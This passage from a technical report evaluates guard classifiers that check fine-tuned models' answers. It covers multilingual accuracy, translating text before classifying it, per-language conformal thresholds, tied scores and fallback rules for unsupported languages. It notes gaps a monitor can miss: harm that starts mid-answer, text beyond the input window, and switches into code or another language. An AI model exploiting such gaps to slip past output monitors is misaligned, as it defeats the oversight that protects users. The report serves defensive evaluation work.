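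In an earlier round, the corrected copy alone scored 72.6% on detecting harm that starts partway through an answer, while the average of the two models scored only 47.6%. The average did better on the benchmarks, with an F1 of 81.0 compared with 76.3. A provider worried about tuned models that begin with a refusal and then comply might prefer to give the corrected copy more weight. Astroware doesn't report how many of the matched pairs the released guard gets right.

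### HaloGuard 2.0 in 17 languages

Astroware trained the multilingual version on about 1.06 million answers from PolyGuardMix and then corrected it in the same way. This version scored an average F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts. The next-best guard tested on the same labels, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, scored 78.1. Gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.0 under a slightly different protocol.

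The lead depends entirely on the correction, because the guard scored only 64.9 before it. Astroware based the corrective examples on the guard's failures on this benchmark, although the examples are new texts rather than copies of test items. The guard's lead would probably be smaller on an unrelated test.

The classifier's F1 is 85 or more in most of the European languages but only 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. In Hindi, it wrongly flags 12.8% of safe answers, compared with 4.7% in English, and it also misses far more harmful ones, so changing the threshold alone wouldn't fix both problems.

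The multilingual data, PolyGuardMix, also lacks the English data's markers of where the harm in an answer begins. It labels whole answers, so the guard learned from non-English answers that were labelled unsafe from their first token. Labelling answers this way led the English version to judge the request. Astroware reports no matched-pair results for other languages, so a provider should write some pairs in each language it serves.

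The English guard is fast enough to run on a hosting service. On one H100 graphics processor, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it checks 64 answers at once. However, it would miss harm in the middle of a very long answer, because it was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and reads only one window of text at the start and one at the end of anything longer. Answers in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens would reach that limit sooner.

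Astroware's weekly attack exercises include cases where the main model switches to a code block or another language. Tuning can cause similar switches by accident, but *HaloGuard 2.0* gives no error rates for these cases.

### Judging text directly or translating it first

A provider can translate everything into English instead of teaching a classifier many languages. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a system that does this for 132 languages. One component detects the language, a translation model converts any non-English text, and a 3-billion-parameter safety model then writes a short assessment and a label.

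To train the translation model, they used Google's service to translate about 39,000 English texts into all the languages. They tested the system on 500 more texts, translated into each language:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Harmful texts missed | 4% | 35% |
| Safe texts flagged | 1% | 23% |

In the other languages, the F1 for harmful texts is 0.71, the same as a system would get by flagging everything. The 70.4% accuracy is a fairer measure, since flagging everything would be only 55% accurate. The English result may be slightly inflated because the same group of models labelled both the training and test data.

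The safety model's input is always English, so the steps before it must cause nearly all of the loss. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. Their translation model originally covered about 50 languages. After further training, it scored 39.7 BLEU on those and 19.1 on the languages they had added. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

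Another of their measures counts the word changes needed to turn each translation into the reference. On average, the translations needed more than three times as many changes as the reference had words. This is possible only if many translations were far too long, so the model may have been repeating text, as happened in one provider's Yoruba translations in Astroware's training data.

For English and seven other languages, they also tested Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text. The table gives accuracy:

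| Language | X-Guard (translates first) | Llama Guard 3 8B (reads directly) |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Average without English | 77.8% | 79.3% |

The two approaches are about equal on average, although X-Guard starts with a better safety model. Its low scores in French and Spanish are strange, since both are usually easier to translate into English than Hindi or Thai. The scores suggest a fault in one translation model more than a limit of the approach, and X-Guard might do much better with a stronger translator. The test contains only Google translations of English text, so people's own messages would probably be harder to classify.

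Translating first did help with mixed languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan made 100 prompts that each contained three questions in different languages. Half of the prompts had a harmful question in the middle. X-Guard translated the questions one by one and classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard.

X-Guard's developers didn't measure its delay, but a study of a similar guard gives a rough idea. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a guard that, like X-Guard, has 3 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning. It took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a guard that returned only a score took 0.07 seconds. X-Guard also has to translate, so it is likely to be too slow to check an answer while a user waits. Even a fast translator usually needs a complete sentence, which rules out checking each token.

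A translator might change a tool's name in code or JSON, or break the structure. A program could instead extract the text values, translate only those and put them back, though X-Guard wasn't tested this way.

Running the classifier on the original text is therefore the better default wherever a paired test shows that this works. Translation makes sense as a second check in languages where the classifier fails on the original text but succeeds on a translation that a native speaker has approved.

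### A separate threshold for each language

If a classifier's main problem with Swahili is that it gives answers lower scores than in English, a lower threshold for Swahili can recover much of the lost recall.

To set it, the provider collects $n_L$ safe answers in language *L* and sorts their scores from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(n_L)}$. For a target false-positive rate *α*, the threshold is

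$$t_L=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n_L+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The classifier flags any answer that scores above $t_L$. With 1,000 safe answers and a target of 1%, *k* is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A 1% target needs at least 99 safe answers, because with fewer, *k* is larger than the number of scores.

This takes little labelling. Only the highest-scoring answers affect the threshold, so a speaker of the language can read down from the top score until they have found ten safe answers. If 0.2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two, so the reader will usually finish after about a dozen answers.

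Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day in each of three languages, and 200 of them in each language are harmful. The error rates are invented:

| Language and threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 1% | 170 | 998 | 15% |
| Swahili, English threshold | 40% | 0.2% | 80 | 200 | 29% |
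| Swahili, own threshold | 65% | 1% | 130 | 998 | 12% |
| Thai, English threshold | 92% | 5% | 184 | 4,990 | 4% |
| Thai, own threshold | 70% | 1% | 140 | 998 | 12% |

In Swahili, the new threshold catches 50 more harmful answers a day but also flags about 800 more safe ones, or about 16 for each additional harmful answer caught. In Thai, it removes about 4,000 false alarms but misses 44 more harmful answers. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the type of harm and on what happens to flagged answers, because a false alarm does less damage when the service sends the answer to a reviewer than when it deletes it.

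Speakers of all three languages now face the same rate of false alarms, but the classifier still catches a larger share of harmful answers in English. Equalising recall would require labelled harmful answers in each language, which are much harder to collect than safe ones.

### What a guaranteed false-positive rate assumes

The quantile formula comes from conformal prediction, a method that guarantees the false-positive rate under one assumption. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to classifiers that detect phishing and spam emails.

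The assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the safe texts used to set the threshold and the safe texts that arrive later behave like random draws from the same source. A new safe text is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a ranking with the 1,000 earlier ones. The classifier flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,001, or just under 1%.

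This is an average over all the samples a provider might have drawn. For any one sample of 1,000, the actual false-positive rate would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. For a sample of only 100, it could exceed 3%. Bista and colleagues recommend that the provider collect at least 1,000 safe examples and have people review everything until then.

Tuning can break the assumption that new answers come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. This happens, for example, if a provider sets the threshold on English prose and the customer's model starts to answer in JSON. Even a smaller change can raise the false-positive rate. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on one collection of legitimate emails, and the classifier then flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection. The provider therefore has to reset the threshold using safe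 answers from the tuned model, and do so again after any change to the classifier.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup. Suppose 95% of a service's answers are in English and 5% in Swahili, and the provider sets one threshold for both. The overall false-positive rate could be 1% with a rate of 0.5% in English and 10.5% in Swahili. Separate thresholds prevent this, but each language then needs its own sample.

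The method also doesn't guarantee any recall. When Bista and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the emails, the conformal threshold lowered the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 89% to 56%. They say they would reject GPT-4o for this task.

### When the scores can't be adjusted

GPT-4o did so badly because it used only ten different scores, and a threshold can't split a group of texts with the same score. GPT-4o's next available threshold would have flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails, which was over the limit, so the method had to use one that flagged far fewer.

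The extreme case is a classifier that scores almost everything 0 or 1. Suppose it gives 80% of harmful answers and 3% of safe ones a score of 1, and everything else a score of 0. The provider can have a false-positive rate of 3% or flag nothing, with no setting in between.

Na found this pattern in the slow reasoning guard, where 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1. Limiting the guard's false-positive rate to 1% cut its recall by about 90%. This is probably because the guard's reasoning determines the label before the guard writes it, so the label's probability no longer reflects any uncertainty. Standard methods of rescaling scores don't help, because they keep the texts in the same order and can't separate ties.

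Averaging the scores from several runs of the model can raise recall. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, a single run produced 33 different scores and a recall of 29%. Averaging three runs produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73%. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases. But using three runs triples the cost of each check.

Otherwise, the provider needs a classifier whose scores are more spread out. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, returns a score without writing reasoning and is well calibrated (calibration error 0.043). The provider can also use such scores to choose which cases to send to a person. Setting aside the half of cases with the least certain scores reduced ResponseGuard's error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

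Na doesn't report results by language. A classifier could have well-spread scores in English and still score nearly all Amharic text close to 0, so a provider should look at the distribution in each language before relying on separate thresholds.

### What to do with an unsupported language

Some languages will fail every test, and for others no test will exist. The provider then needs a fallback rule that takes effect when a request or answer is in one of these languages. Every option costs the people who speak it something:

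| Fallback | Cost to speakers |
|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | They lose the service. |
| Answer only in a supported language | People who can't read that language lose the service, and others get a worse one. |
| Translate the text, then classify it | They wait longer and lose some harmless answers. |
| Have a person review each answer | They may wait hours, and a stranger reads their conversation. |
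| Allow only low-risk uses, such as questions about approved documents | They get fewer features than other users. |

Translating seems the mildest of these, but the harm it does depends on the translator. If a service had X-Guard's average error rates and mistakes were independent, someone who asked five harmless questions would have a 73% chance of having at least one answer blocked, compared with about 5% for an English speaker. The filter would still miss about a third of harmful answers.

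The rule can also affect many more people than the provider expects. If the maternal-health charity in India had refused romanized text, it would have rejected about four-fifths of its Hindi messages, even though Hindi would count as a supported language. Language detectors also make mistakes, so speakers of a supported language may sometimes get the fallback.

The fallback should therefore depend on what the tuned model can do. A weak filter may be enough in any language for a model that answers questions about bus times from a fixed timetable. A model that gives chemistry advice or runs commands needs a stricter rule, and refusing requests in a language may be justified until the provider has tested the filter in it.

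A strict fallback can also become permanent. People who keep getting refusals may switch to English or leave, so demand for their language looks smaller than it is. Providers can partly correct for this by counting how many different people reach the fallback in each language, including those who try only once, and using the counts to decide which language to test next.
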